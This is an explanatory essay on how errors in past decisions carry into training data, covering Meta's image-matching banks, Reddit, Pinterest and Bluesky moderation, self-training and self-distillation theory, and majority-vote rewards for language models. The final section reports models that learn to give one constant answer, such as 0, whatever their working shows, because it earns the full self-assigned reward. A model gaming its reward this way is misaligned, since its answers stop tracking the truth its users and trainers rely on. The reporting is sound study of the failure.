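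A cheaper check is to look for areas whose records seem unusual compared with those of similar places, as *Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes. The paper warns that such a difference is not an estimate of how much crime is missing from the records. The method also uses crime records to identify similar places, so if a whole group of similar neighbourhoods had stopped calling the police, none of them would stand out.

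## Content moderation: when removals become precedents

Online platforms usually remove a post because they decide it broke a rule, and they both write the rule and decide what it means. Whether a burglary happened, by contrast, doesn't depend on anyone reporting it. Platforms also apply one decision to every copy of a post, so a single mistake can cause many wrong removals before anyone trains a model on it.

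### One cartoon in Meta's image bank

In September 2020, during protests over a police killing, a Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon based on the national police crest. It showed three officers beating someone who lay bleeding on the ground. Sixteen months later, Meta's software removed the cartoon because a reviewer had mistakenly added it to a Media Matching Service bank, a collection of images that the software looks for across Meta's platforms. This bank was for material from criminal organisations.

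The user took the case to the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions. According to the Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022), the software had removed other copies too. Users appealed against 215 of these removals, and reviewers reversed 210 (98 per cent). The cartoon still stayed in the bank until the Board took up the case.

Meta had safeguards against this. Two reviewers had to agree before an image could be added to this type of bank. Another system monitored banked images for high numbers of successful appeals, and it alerted Meta's engineers around the time of the removal. A month later, nobody had reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers had told the teams responsible for checking it.

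When the user appealed, Meta upheld the removal, but under its policy on violence and incitement instead of the one on dangerous organisations. It later accepted that neither policy applied. A measure of agreement would count the removal and the appeal decision as a match, although they relied on different policies and were both wrong.

The 98 per cent figure covers only the removals that users appealed. Meta would not let the Board disclose the total number of removals, saying the number did not accurately reflect the quality of the matching system. Meta also could not tell the Board how accurate its banks were for each content policy.

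The Board recommended that Meta reassess banked images with high rates of appeal and of successful appeal, limit how long a wrong entry could stay after someone flagged it, and publish error rates for each policy. In *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, Meta accepts the first recommendation in part and describes an "appeals circuit breaker". This feature pauses an entry for another review after a small number of successful appeals, provided they are a reasonable share of all appeals. Not all the teams running banks had it yet. Some established banks already pulled entries with high appeal rates for possible review within 48 hours, but Meta said that time limits would continue to vary between banks.

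Meta refused to publish the error rates. It argued that figures for the banks alone would mislead, because a later step can correct an earlier mistake. But in the cartoon case, the later step corrected 210 removals and did not fix their cause. Meta has since invested more in the two-reviewer check, which its *H1 2025 Report on the Oversight Board* credits with reducing wrongful removals.

### How matching differs from training

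Software turns each image in an image bank into a hash, a string of data that works like a fingerprint, and looks for images that match it. Depending on the bank, it then deletes the match, puts a warning screen over it or leaves it alone. The bank doesn't learn anything from the images in it, so the entry for the Colombian cartoon had no effect on a different cartoon about the police.

A model trained on the same removal might have flagged other drawings of officers with batons, and Meta could not have corrected it by deleting a single entry. In an earlier case, a classifier trained to detect nudity removed a Brazilian Instagram post about the symptoms of breast cancer, although Meta's rules allowed such images and the words "Breast Cancer" appeared on it in Portuguese. To fix this, Meta had to improve how its software recognised text and other context. According to the Oversight Board's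 *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024), over 30 days in 2023 the change sent human reviewers 2,500 posts that the software would previously have removed.

In both matching and training, a past decision becomes the standard for later ones. If one wrong entry removes 1,000 copies of an image, the log contains 1,000 removals based on a single judgement. Engineers who trained a classifier on that log would give it the same mistake 1,000 times. Meta's banks can also give guidance to reviewers looking at a banked image, so the old decision may influence the people who are supposed to check it.

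Entries missing from the bank are harder to notice than wrong ones. The Board's 2024 paper describes two sexualised deepfakes, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta added the American image to the bank because of media reports. The Indian image had no such reports, and Meta added it only after the Board asked. A wrongful removal gives somebody a reason to appeal, but when an image is missing from the bank, victims have to find and report each copy themselves.

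In the cartoon case, the evidence against the entry came from reviewers who re-examined the removed posts. This check would be weaker if appeals went to a model trained on the same removals. OECD's *Meta Replaces Human Content Moderators with AI, Raising Rights Concerns* (2026), an AI-written summary of press coverage, reports that Meta had replaced about half of its human moderation with AI by June 2026 and aimed to replace over 90 per cent by the end of the year. The Oversight Board's co-chairs, Aswad, Carozza and colleagues, in *Meta’s Latest Approach Helps Deliver Content Moderation At Scale*, welcome the possible gains in accuracy but call for independent oversight and regular audits of how the models perform.

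### Why there is often no separate true outcome

A borrower who repays a loan proves a prediction of default wrong. No such event shows whether a moderator was right to remove a post. The true outcome is the correct decision under the rules, which someone has to determine by interpreting them. This was easy for the cartoon, since Meta agreed that no rule applied, but it can be much harder when the rules are long and full of exceptions. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026) counted 26,298 words in Meta's moderation policy and 3,014 in that of Bluesky, a smaller social network.

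Moderators who know a community well still disagree about its rules. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million actions by moderators in 24 communities on Reddit, a discussion site moderated mostly by volunteers. In about one case in seven, at least two moderators had taken opposite actions on the same comment. These disputes were relatively common over trolling, where the decision depends on the writer's intent, and rare over matters such as formatting.

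Some disputes were corrections of obvious mistakes. Almost half of the disputes involved a bot, often one that removed comments containing certain words. One bot enforcing a ban on transgender topics removed a comment because "entrenched" contains the letters "tren". But slightly more than half of the disputes were between people.

The researchers treated the last action in each case as correct because it was the decision that stood. This is reasonable, but it means that which decision counts as correct depends on who acted last. When one moderator reversed another's decision, the one who reversed it had been a moderator for only 51 days longer on average.

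An undisputed decision may reflect only one moderator's judgment. The 4.3 million actions concerned about 3.7 million comments, so more than four-fifths of the comments must have had only one action. Nobody knows how many of these a second moderator would have reversed. The communities had chosen to publish their logs and were mostly political or controversial, so the one-in-seven rate may not hold elsewhere on Reddit.

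Alipour and colleagues then asked six language models to decide a balanced selection of cases. The best, Llama 70B, scored 0.61 on undisputed cases and about 0.51 on cases where people had disagreed. The score runs from 0 to 1, and random guessing would get about 0.5. A low score on disputed cases may mean that the model judged badly, or that it agreed with the overruled moderator.

### Checking decisions against the rules

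In *Escaping the Agreement Trap*, Reddit researchers O'Herlihy and Català (2026) argue that when the rules allow more than one decision, comparing a model's decisions with past ones penalises the model for valid choices that differ. They suggest checking instead whether the written rules support the model's decision, whatever the human moderator decided.

Their method uses two models. The first decides whether to approve or remove a post. The second, the auditor, receives the post, the decision, Reddit's general rules, the community's own rules and its precedents. It then works through these steps:

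1. It explains how the rules might lead to the decision and cites a specific rule.
2. It rates how much weight precedent should have.
3. It says whether the rules could also support the opposite decision.
4. It classifies the decision as clearly supported, plausibly supported or indefensible.

The Defensibility Index is the share of decisions in the first two classes. The Ambiguity Index is the share of decisions for which the auditor answers yes in step 3.

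O'Herlihy and Català applied the method to more than 193,000 past cases. They report the main results for a random sample of 26,902 decisions from 398 communities, and for a sample of 19,899 chosen to include more contested cases. The auditor was Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a Google model.

| Measure | Random sample | Contested sample |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with human moderators (F1) | 45.7% | 54.3% |
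| Defensible under the rules | 92.3% | 87.3% |
| Rules could support the opposite decision | 18.3% | 24.9% |
| False negatives that were defensible | 79.8% | 80.6% |
| Agreed with the moderator but indefensible | about 6% | 5.8% |

A false negative here is a post that a moderator removed and the model approved. The auditor found that the rules supported the model's decision in about four-fifths of these cases. The researchers conclude that scoring models against past decisions mostly penalises them for following the written rules.

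The last row matters most for institutional errors because it counts decisions in which the model may have repeated a moderator's mistake. In the contested sample, the model and the moderators disagreed on 6,760 cases, and the auditor found the model's decision indefensible in 1,311 of them. The auditor also found the decision indefensible in about 1,150 cases where the model and the moderators agreed. If the auditor was right, nearly half of the model's indefensible decisions would have been scored as correct when compared with past decisions.

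The researchers also tested how the wording of the rules affected the results. The same auditor checked each of 37,286 decisions from AskReddit, a large community, against all three versions of its rules.

| Version of the rules | Defensible | Rules could support the opposite decision |
|---|---|---|
| Headings only | 97.4% | 18.2% |
| Headings with short descriptions | 98.0% | 8.8% |
| Full text with examples and exceptions | 98.1% | 7.4% |

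Adding detail made the rules less ambiguous, mostly for removals, but barely changed how many decisions passed. With headings alone, the auditor judged that the rules could also support approval for 32.0 per cent of removed posts, compared with 10.2 per cent with either fuller version.

### How much the audit can prove

The figures of 45.7 and 92.3 per cent cannot be compared directly because they are on different scales. F1 combines the share of the model's removals that moderators also make with the share of moderators' removals that the model also makes, and it ignores posts that both approve. Suppose moderators remove 100 posts out of 1,000, and a model removes 50 of those and 50 others. The model and the moderators agree on 90 per cent of posts, but F1 is 50 per cent.

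The model disagreed with the moderators in 6,760 of the 19,899 cases in the contested sample, so it agreed with them 66 per cent of the time. By this measure, the gap between agreement and defensibility is 21 percentage points, compared with the 33 that the paper reports.

A decision is also much easier to defend than to get right. A removal needs a rule that authorises it, but an approval needs only the absence of a clear violation. All false negatives are approvals, the kind of decision most likely to pass an audit. To find out whether the model or the moderators had followed the rules better, somebody would have to audit the moderators' decisions in the same way.

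Vague rules also let opposite decisions on similar posts pass an audit, which can hide a systematic error. Suppose a community bans "low-effort" posts, and its moderators remove 60 of 100 short jokes written in one dialect but 20 of 100 similar jokes in another. An auditor could find all 200 decisions defensible, and the community would score 100 per cent despite removing jokes in the first dialect three times as often. Detecting this requires comparing cases, which the Defensibility Index doesn't do.

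The auditor is itself a model, so its verdicts could reflect its own biases. O'Herlihy and Català reply that if the auditor were simply biased towards the first model's decisions, few of them would pass. This is backwards, because an auditor with that bias would pass more of them. The concern is practical, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite was both the moderator and the auditor in a test on the contested cases, described in a technical appendix. The AskReddit experiment is a better reply because it shows that the auditor's answers depend partly on the text of the rules, though it doesn't show that the auditor interprets them correctly.

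People checked the auditor on only 30 cases. Ratings from 121 respondents had a correlation of 0.66 with the auditor's. Each case received over 100 ratings, so the averages are reliable for those cases, but 30 cases are too few to show whether the auditor works for particular communities or kinds of rule.

The auditor's verdicts were not always consistent either. The researchers repeated the audit 1,000 times on each of 100 contested cases. In 44 of them, it classified the decision as indefensible in between 10 and 90 per cent of runs. Half of the 100 were chosen because their verdicts had changed in earlier tests, so the rate would be lower among ordinary cases. But about a quarter of the other 50, which were supposedly stable, were unstable too.

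Other evidence suggests that models struggle with this kind of task. In *RuleSafe-VL*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on moderation rules taken from real platforms. On questions about how rules affect one another, such as whether one is an exception to another, the best model scored 64.8 out of 100 and human experts scored 86.7. On questions about whether there was enough information to decide a case, the best model scored 64.5 and the experts 88.9. Giving the models a structured version of the rules raised the second score by at most 5.5 points. Newer models may do better, but the ones tested date from spring 2026 or earlier, as does the auditor in the Reddit study.

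The audit is probably more useful for finding unclear rules than for certifying decisions. O'Herlihy and Català propose automating moderation only in communities where at least 90 per cent of decisions are defensible and at most 15 per cent are ambiguous, and leaving moderation in the rest to people. About 77 per cent of the 270 communities they examined would qualify. Lowering the first threshold to 85 per cent would not add any communities, so the limit on ambiguity was what excluded the others.

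Even the Ambiguity Index needs careful interpretation, because the rules support the opposite decision both when a case is ambiguous and when the model is plainly wrong. By a rough calculation from the paper's figures, the auditor had called about 30 per cent of the "ambiguous" cases in the random sample indefensible. Reddit has not used the method to moderate live posts.

### Expert labels at Pinterest

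Pinterest, an image-sharing platform, tests both human moderators and language models against a "Golden Set" of posts that its own specialists label according to the written policy (Tian, Paine and colleagues, *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest*, 2026).

The framework distinguishes reliability (how consistently reviewers agree with one another) from correctness (how well their decisions match the Golden Set). If reliability is low, the policy may be unclear or the training poor. If reliability is high but correctness is low, the reviewers are making the same mistake. Meta's two-reviewer rule could detect only low reliability, because two people who misread the cartoon in the same way would have agreed to bank it.

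On adult content, a majority vote of three ordinary reviewers was 3.6 percentage points more accurate than a single reviewer. GPT-5 with one set of instructions was 0.9 points more accurate than a single reviewer, but the other seven model setups were 3 to 11 points less accurate. Gemini 2.5 Pro with one set of instructions found 22.5 points more of the violating posts than a single reviewer did, but wrongly flagged 47.7 points more of the harmless ones. Tian and colleagues report only these differences, not how accurate each reviewer or model was.

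Pinterest draws candidates for its Golden Set from sources such as user reports and the samples it uses to estimate how common violations are. An algorithm then prioritizes posts unlike those already in the set. Choosing posts from past removals instead would leave out the kinds of violation that moderators had always missed.

When the policy changes, the specialists relabel the existing set, and the company judges everyone against the new labels. But if a model is trained on old removals, decisions that were correct under the old policy stay in its training data even when they are wrong under the new one.

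After deployment, Pinterest also keeps testing its models on newly added posts, to see whether they can handle new kinds of content, and on an unchanged version of the set, to detect technical faults. These checks matter more now that Pinterest estimates how common violations are with a language model instead of the three-person vote, at less than a thirtieth of the cost.

The Golden Set is better evidence than a log of past removals, because specialists examine each post specifically to get the label right. But they work for the company and are trained to apply its policy as the company intends. If they share a misreading, the framework will count correct readings of the policy as errors.

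### Rules and precedents on Bluesky

Majumdar and colleagues tested whether models moderate better when they get the rules or examples of past decisions. They used Bluesky because its posts and moderation labels are public. Two of the researchers labelled 4,000 posts under Bluesky's policy, and a third settled their disagreements.

On 1,000 randomly chosen posts, the best model, Gemini 3.5, achieved an F1 score of 0.60 with the full rules and 0.59 with past decisions. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22. Because only 27 of the posts were unsafe, a few different posts could have changed these scores noticeably. Gemini with the rules found about 18 of the 27 and wrongly flagged about 15 safe posts, while Bluesky's system found about three and wrongly flagged none.

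The researchers also examined 1,000 posts that Bluesky hadn't labelled but that closely resembled ones it had, and judged 34.6 per cent of them unsafe. Because they had looked for likely misses, this figure isn't an estimate for the whole platform, but it shows how misleading Bluesky's own records would be as a test. Gemini flagged roughly 375 of the posts, and the researchers agreed with about 300 of those decisions. Measured against Bluesky's labels, all of Gemini's flags on these posts would have counted as errors, and Bluesky's own system would have scored 100 per cent.

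Models did best when the precedents were typical examples of each kind of violation. When they were instead given the past violations most similar to the post under review, their performance fell sharply because they flagged too many posts, particularly as rude. A harmless post can closely resemble one that a moderator removed, and a list of similar removals doesn't show where moderators drew the line. Detailed rules, by contrast, roughly halved the share of posts that models flagged.

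The researchers who supplied the reference labels were not professional moderators. They agreed closely on whether posts were safe, with a kappa of 0.81, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect. But when two of them chose which of two models had made the better decision in cases where the models disagreed, their kappa was only 0.27. When one model labelled a post rude and the other labelled it safe, the two researchers made the same choice 40 per cent of the time.

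## Self-distillation and pseudo-labels: which errors wash out and which stay

Labelling 4,000 posts by hand, as Majumdar and colleagues did for Bluesky, is slow. A common shortcut is to label some cases by hand and let a model label the rest. Training on predicted labels can make a model more accurate, because it corrects some of the mistakes in the original labels. Which mistakes it corrects depends mainly on how they are spread among similar cases.

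### How a confident mistake becomes training data

Amini, Feofanov and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Training*, describe the standard procedure:

1. Train a model on the labelled cases.
2. Use the model to predict labels for the unlabelled cases.
3. Keep the predictions whose confidence is above a threshold, such as 90 per cent, and add them to the training data as pseudo-labels.
4. Train a new model on the larger dataset and repeat, until every case has a label or no more predictions pass the threshold.

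If engineers kept every prediction in the first round, the new model would perform just like the old one. The confidence threshold also rests on the assumption that the model makes most of its mistakes when it is nearly undecided.

That assumption fails when staff made the same mistake consistently. Suppose a council trains a model to sort tenants' messages into urgent and routine, and its staff have always marked complaints about damp as routine, even when someone in the home was ill. The model gives a new complaint about damp a 97 per cent chance of being routine, which passes the threshold. The next model trains on dozens more such complaints, all marked routine, and its confidence rises to 99 per cent. A rule that staff always followed is easy to learn, so these mistakes are among the model's most confident predictions.

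When a model trains on its own wrong predictions, it becomes more confident in them and harder to change. Arazo, Ortego and colleagues (2019) call this **confirmation bias** in *Pseudo-Labeling and Confirmation Bias in Deep Semi-Supervised Learning*. Hard pseudo-labels, which keep only the most likely answer, make it worse, as in Taori and Hashimoto's nurse example. Liu, Desrosiers and colleagues (2021) explain in *Segmentation with mixed supervision* that these labels push uncertain predictions to extremes and can cause early errors that later training doesn't undo. Soft pseudo-labels avoid some of this damage by keeping the probability of each possible answer.

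In Arazo and colleagues' tests on photographs in ten categories, simple pseudo-labelling with 4,000 hand-labelled images had an error rate of 11.4 per cent. Blending pairs of images and their labels, which makes a model less confident, reduced the error rate to 7.2 per cent. With only 500 hand-labelled images, it was 32.1 per cent even with blending. A training batch of 100 images contained about one hand-labelled image in that case, so the researchers also set a minimum number of hand-labelled images per batch.

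Text classifiers can also accumulate errors when they train on their own pseudo-labels. Karisani (2024), in *Neural Networks Against (and For) Self-Training*, started with 300 labelled documents and added pseudo-labels that the classifier had assigned with at least 90 per cent confidence. Accuracy rose from 81.5 to 83.3 per cent on Amazon reviews but fell from 89.1 to 88.3 per cent on Yelp reviews. The test favoured self-training because Karisani used some of the labelled documents to choose how many pseudo-labels to add, and adding all of them caused wrong labels to accumulate. Karisani's own method trains on the pseudo-labels first and the hand-made labels last, since neural networks tend to forget what they learned earlier. It reached 92.6 per cent on Yelp.

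Both remedies pull the model back towards the hand-made labels, which is where the council's mistake about damp came from.

The problem won't show up in the model's training score either, because that score measures only agreement with the pseudo-labels. In the experiments in *Meta Pseudo Labels* (2020), a lower score was a good sign because it meant the new model had not settled too early on the old model's answers.

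### Averaging over similar cases

In self-distillation, a new model learns from an earlier model's outputs, often for the same cases. If it copied them exactly, nothing would change, as in Hardt's analysis of perfectly fitted models. But regularisation usually stops a model from matching every label, so its answer for one case depends partly on the labels of similar cases.

Jeong and Chung (2024), in *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise*, show that self-distillation in effect averages labels over similar cases. Take 100 similar applications, all of which an office should have approved. In one version, staff refused 30 of them through random slips. In the other, they refused 60 because of a rule that should not have applied. Averaging gives every application the most common label:

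| | 30 random slips | 60 refusals under one rule |
|---|---|---|
| Decision after averaging | approve all 100 | refuse all 100 |
| Accuracy before / after | 70% / 100% | 40% / 0% |
| Model's agreement with old / new labels | 70% / 100% | 60% / 100% |

In the first version, averaging corrects 30 mistakes. In the second, it overturns the 40 correct decisions staff had made, and the wrong answer becomes unanimous. Agreement rises to 100 per cent in both. A rising agreement rate therefore doesn't show whether an organisation that retrains on predicted labels is removing its random slips or spreading a shared error.

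Averaging usually takes several rounds. Jeong and Chung's formula gives each possible answer a score made up of three parts:

score = pᵗ × (the case's own label) + (qᵗ − pᵗ) × (the average label of similar cases) + (1 − qᵗ) × (an even split between all answers).

Here t is the number of models trained so far, counting the first, and p and q are numbers between 0 and 1, with q larger than p. The values of p and q depend on the regularisation, the amount of data and how similar the cases are. If p = 0.6 and q = 0.9, the first model puts 60 per cent of the weight on the case's own label and 30 per cent on the average. For an applicant refused by mistake in the first version, the first model's score for refusal is 0.74. The score falls to 0.59, 0.51 and 0.46 in the next three models, so the fourth model approves the applicant. By the fifth model in the second version, no applicant whom staff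 had rightly approved is still approved.

Too many rounds also do harm, because the even split gradually gains weight. By the twentieth model it has 88 per cent of the weight, and the scores for approval and refusal are close to equal.

### When the true answer wins

Jeong and Chung prove that self-distillation labels every case correctly if, among cases of each true class,

share with the correct label > share with any one wrong label + 1/((q/p)ᵗ − 1).

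The last term is a safety margin that shrinks with every round. With the same p and q, it is 42 percentage points for the third model and 25 for the fourth. In the first version of the example, the correct label leads by 40 points, so the fourth model is the first to get every case right.

This condition compares the correct label with each wrong label separately, so the total error rate matters less than whether the errors fall on the same label. Suppose an office sorts cases into ten categories and gets 60 per cent of them wrong. If the mistakes are spread evenly over the nine wrong categories, each gets under 7 per cent of the cases and the correct one gets 40 per cent, so averaging recovers the correct label. If a rule sends all the mistakes to one category, that category gets 60 per cent and averaging produces the wrong label. *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017) had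 already found a similar limit in experiments with ordinary training, where neural networks still performed well with patterned errors as long as the correct label remained the most common by a small margin.

Jeong and Chung tested their theory on photographs in 100 categories. They gave 80 per cent of the training images a wrong label chosen at random and measured errors on test images after each round:

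| Model | Error rate |
|---|---|
| First | 57.3% |
| Second | 55.2% |
| Third | 55.1% |
| Fourth | 54.8% |

Results were similar when one wrong label was twice as likely as any other. But even then, only 1.6 per cent of the images in a category had that wrong label, while 20 per cent had the correct one. The experiment therefore shows that self-distillation reduces scattered errors, but it doesn't test the kind of error an institutional rule would produce.

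Training a second model on the first one's two most likely answers, with equal weight on each, reduced the error rate to 52.5 per cent in one step. In theory, this method also removes the need for a safety margin. But the correct label must still be the most common, and the method can't help with yes-or-no decisions, where the two most likely answers are always yes and no.

The theory treats all cases with the same true label as equally similar, but a real model may distinguish the people a rule affects. Suppose 1,000 applicants deserve approval and 50 of them come from a town that staff distrust. Staff refuse 40 of the 50 and approve everyone else. Only 4 per cent of the labels are wrong, so averaging over all 1,000 would correct them. But a model that can identify where applicants live will compare the 50 mainly with one another, and 80 per cent of their labels are refusals, so averaging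 would label all 50 as refusals. A low error rate across the whole organisation therefore gives little protection to a small group that the model can recognise.

### What later theory adds

In an influential early explanation, Mobahi, Farajtabar and Bartlett (2020) found that each round of self-distillation acted like stronger regularisation in the setting they studied. Jeong and Chung summarise this as the model using fewer and fewer basic patterns to make its predictions. A few rounds stop it from fitting noise, but after too many it can't fit real patterns either.

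*Why Self-Training Helps and Hurts* (Wu, Yang and Sun, 2026) gives exact formulas for this trade-off in linear regression with more features than training cases. The first model learns from labels with random noise, and each later model learns only from its predecessor's predictions on new cases. The table applies the formulas to an invented example with twice as many features as cases, a signal variance of 25 and a noise variance of 4. The signal lies entirely along the strongest pattern in the features. Errors are squared and rounded.

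| Rounds of self-training | Random error | Lost signal | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.04 | 0.04 | 4.07 |
| 1 | 2.05 | 0.14 | 2.19 |
| 2 | 1.06 | 0.31 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.53 | 1.09 |
| 4 | 0.31 | 0.79 | 1.10 |
| 5 | 0.18 | 1.10 | 1.28 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 3.07 | 3.11 |

The best time to stop is after three rounds. Wu and colleagues use "systematic error" to mean the signal that the model gradually forgets, not a mistake shared by the labels. Their theory treats the noise-free part of the labels as the truth, so a consistent penalty against one group would count as signal, as in Hardt's formula. The penalty would last longest if it followed a strong pattern in the data.

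Engineers who still have the original labels can mix them with the model's predictions. Dang, Patil and Rinaldo (2026), in *Optimal Unconstrained Self-Distillation in Ridge Regression*, prove that for a common type of regularised linear model, a model trained on the best mix beats the first model at almost every strength of regularisation. The best mix sometimes gives the predictions more than 100 per cent of the weight, so that the original labels count negatively, and sometimes gives the predictions a negative weight. The proof makes no assumption about where the labels came from, but the paper's method for choosing the weight uses only the training labels. If all those labels contained the same penalty, the method would choose the mix that best reproduced it.

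In *Self-Boost via Optimal Retraining*, Javanmard, Das and colleagues (2025) work out the best way to combine a recorded label with a model's prediction in yes-or-no problems. They assume that each label has the same chance, below 50 per cent, of being wrong, independently of the others. Their rule treats both the label and the prediction as evidence about the truth. If 10 per cent of labels are wrong, a recorded yes multiplies the odds of a true yes by 9 (0.9/0.1). If 45 per cent are wrong, it multiplies them by only about 1.2, so the rule relies much more on the prediction.

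The researchers tested a practical version on two sets of images with 45 per cent of the labels flipped. They compared it with retraining on predictions alone, and with keeping only the cases where the prediction matched the recorded label. The table shows average accuracy over three runs:

| Method | Pneumonia images: start / round 1 / round 10 | Pho or ramen: start / round 1 / round 10 |
|---|---|---|
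| Predictions alone | 64.6 / 67.2 / 68.1% | 58.1 / 61.3 / 62.6% |
| Matching cases only | 64.6 / 68.3 / 70.0% | 58.1 / 63.6 / 64.9% |
| Weighted combination | 64.6 / 65.1 / 71.4% | 58.1 / 60.5 / 76.6% |

All three methods improved on the first model, and the weighted combination did best after ten rounds. Javanmard and colleagues also prove that retraining helps a poor first model but can hurt one that is already good.

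These gains depend on the errors being independent. If staff wrongly refused 60 per cent of the good applicants in one group, a recorded refusal in that group would be weak evidence about the applicant, but a rule based on the organisation's average error rate would treat it as strong evidence. Keeping only the cases where the model's prediction matches the recorded decision could make things worse. If the model has learned to refuse the group, the wrongful refusals would stay in the training data and the approvals that contradict them would drop out. The researchers list other kinds of label error and nonlinear models as future work.

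### Why predictions cannot settle which model to trust

Engineers sometimes have only a trained model and new, unlabelled cases. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (Dang, Patil and Rinaldo, 2026) studies whether they can still improve on the model by training a student on its predictions and combining the two.

Under assumptions close to Jeong and Chung's, with two classes, the student can correct the first model's mistakes if there are few enough. If just under half of the first model's labels are wrong, the student repeats those labels. If more than half are wrong, the student's accuracy falls to zero as the number of cases grows, as it did for the 60 refusals.

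A suitable combination of two students' scores can reach 100 per cent accuracy even when most of the original labels are wrong. The second student trains on the first one's predictions, and its scores are slightly closer to 50-50. Extending that small shift far enough reverses every answer. Engineers need to know whether most of the original labels are wrong before using this method, because otherwise it would turn right answers into wrong ones.

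The engineers can't determine from the predictions how much to rely on the first model and how much on the student. Dang and colleagues prove this by imagining two worlds with identical cases and identical models. In one, the true outcomes follow the first model, apart from random noise, and in the other they follow the student. The engineers would see the same data in both worlds, but they should rely entirely on the first model in one and entirely on the student in the other. More unlabelled cases or computing power would not help them choose.

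The strength of regularisation can determine whether the student is more accurate than the first model. In one test on photographs with a fifth of the training labels corrupted, the student's accuracy was 57.3 per cent at one strength, compared with 54.0 per cent for the first model. At a stronger setting, the student's accuracy was 47.3 per cent, compared with 57.7 per cent for the first model.

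Engineers can choose the right combination with a small set of independently labelled cases, without retraining anything. They compare both models' errors on those cases and calculate the weight from three averages. *Robust Self-Training with Closed-loop Label Correction for Learning from Noisy Labels* (2026) likewise uses a clean labelled set to stop a self-training model from drifting from the truth. An organisation has to get those labels from someone who checks the true outcomes, not from its own files.

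## Language models rewarded for agreeing with themselves

Independently checked answers are also scarce for the hard problems on which developers train language models. Some developers therefore let the model vote. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. The reward usually depends on whether an answer matches a known solution. A majority-vote reward uses the model's own most common answer instead:

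1. The model produces several answers to the same problem, such as 32.
2. A program finds the most common final answer and treats it as correct.
3. Every answer that matches it earns a reward of 1, and every other answer earns 0.
4. Training makes the rewarded answers more likely, and the cycle repeats with other problems.

The most common answer serves as a pseudo-label, which can change at every training step because the model changes. The average reward equals the majority share, the fraction of answers that match the most common one, so it measures the model's agreement with its own latest votes.

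### What happens to a single problem

Suppose a problem has two possible answers, A and B, and the model gives A with probability p. The model answers three times, and each answer that matches the majority earns a reward of 1. An answer of A earns the reward unless both of the others are B, so its expected reward is 1 − (1 − p)². The expected reward for B is 1 − p². The difference is 2p − 1, so A earns more on average whenever the model already gives it more than half the time. If p is 0.6, A earns 0.84 on average and B earns 0.64.

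Training then makes A more likely, and its advantage grows. Ding (2026), in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*, calculates that each update changes the log-odds of A, log(p/(1 − p)), in proportion to

p(1 − p)(2p − 1).

This is positive for every p between 1/2 and 1, so p keeps rising towards 1. The formula doesn't depend on which answer is right, so if the right answer is B, accuracy falls from 40 per cent towards zero while the majority share approaches 100 per cent.

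Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, prove for a similar reward that the initially most common answer almost always wins, however many answers there are. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, extend the argument to other rewards a model generates for itself, such as rewards for confidence. All these rewards strengthen the model's initial preferences.

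This training can still be useful. Suppose a model's individual answers are right 55 per cent of the time, but its most common answer is right on 70 problems out of 100. Training it to always give its most common answer to each problem would raise accuracy from 55 to 70 per cent. If training on one problem did not affect the answers to others, accuracy could not rise above 70 per cent.

### Early gains, then collapse

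*Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues, 2025) describes using majority votes to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a language model specialised in mathematics. At its best, the model was about twice as accurate on held-out competition problems as it had been before training. On two of the three training sets, its best accuracy matched the best result from training on true answers.

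The third set, DAPO, had 17,398 harder problems. Accuracy rose for 400 to 600 training steps and then collapsed, while a model trained on true answers kept improving. As accuracy collapsed, the self-assigned reward jumped and the model's outputs moved sharply away from those of the original model. The model had begun to write nearly random text followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. A model that always gives the same answer always agrees with itself, so it earns the highest possible reward.

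Rahman, Shen and colleagues give an especially clear example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (April 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems until it answered 0 regardless of the question. One question asked how much sucrose to add to 100 g of water to get a certain concentration. The model's working reached the correct 68.4 g, but its final answer was 0. Another asked for the maximum speed of a wheel, and the model derived the correct formula but again answered 0. Both responses earned the full reward of 1.0 because the model's other answers to each question were also 0.

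Accuracy can also stall without collapsing. Yang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *From the Inside Out*, tracked the majority share and accuracy while training Qwen2.5-7B on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 problems. The majority share rose much faster under voting than under training on the true answers. Accuracy under voting rose from 7.5 to 22.1 per cent, then levelled off around step 125, when the majority share neared its maximum. Near-unanimous votes can therefore be mostly wrong. Training on the true answers raised accuracy to 62.7 per cent, but that model was trained on the answers to its own test, so the comparison exaggerates how much accuracy is lost by voting.

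### How wrong votes can cancel out

The single-problem argument can't explain all the gains from voting. Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, cite an earlier experiment in which majority-vote training raised the accuracy of a model's most common answers from 66.4 to 85.2 per cent. If training had only moved the model's answers to each problem towards the initial majority answer, that accuracy could not have risen.

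Their explanation, published in October 2026, is that each training step combines many problems and changes parameters the model uses for all of them. In a typical batch, a problem's own vote accounted for less than 1 per cent of the change in the model's response to it. The first batch used to train Qwen3-4B-Base included 76 problems where the majority answer was wrong but at least one answer was correct. The combined update still made correct answers more likely on 82 per cent of these problems.

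Wrong votes matter less in a large batch if each one pushes the model in a different direction. The combined push from 100 unrelated errors is only about 10 times as large as the push from one, while 100 equal pushes in the same direction combine into one 100 times as large. Correct answers have something in common, such as sound algebra, so their pushes partly add up.

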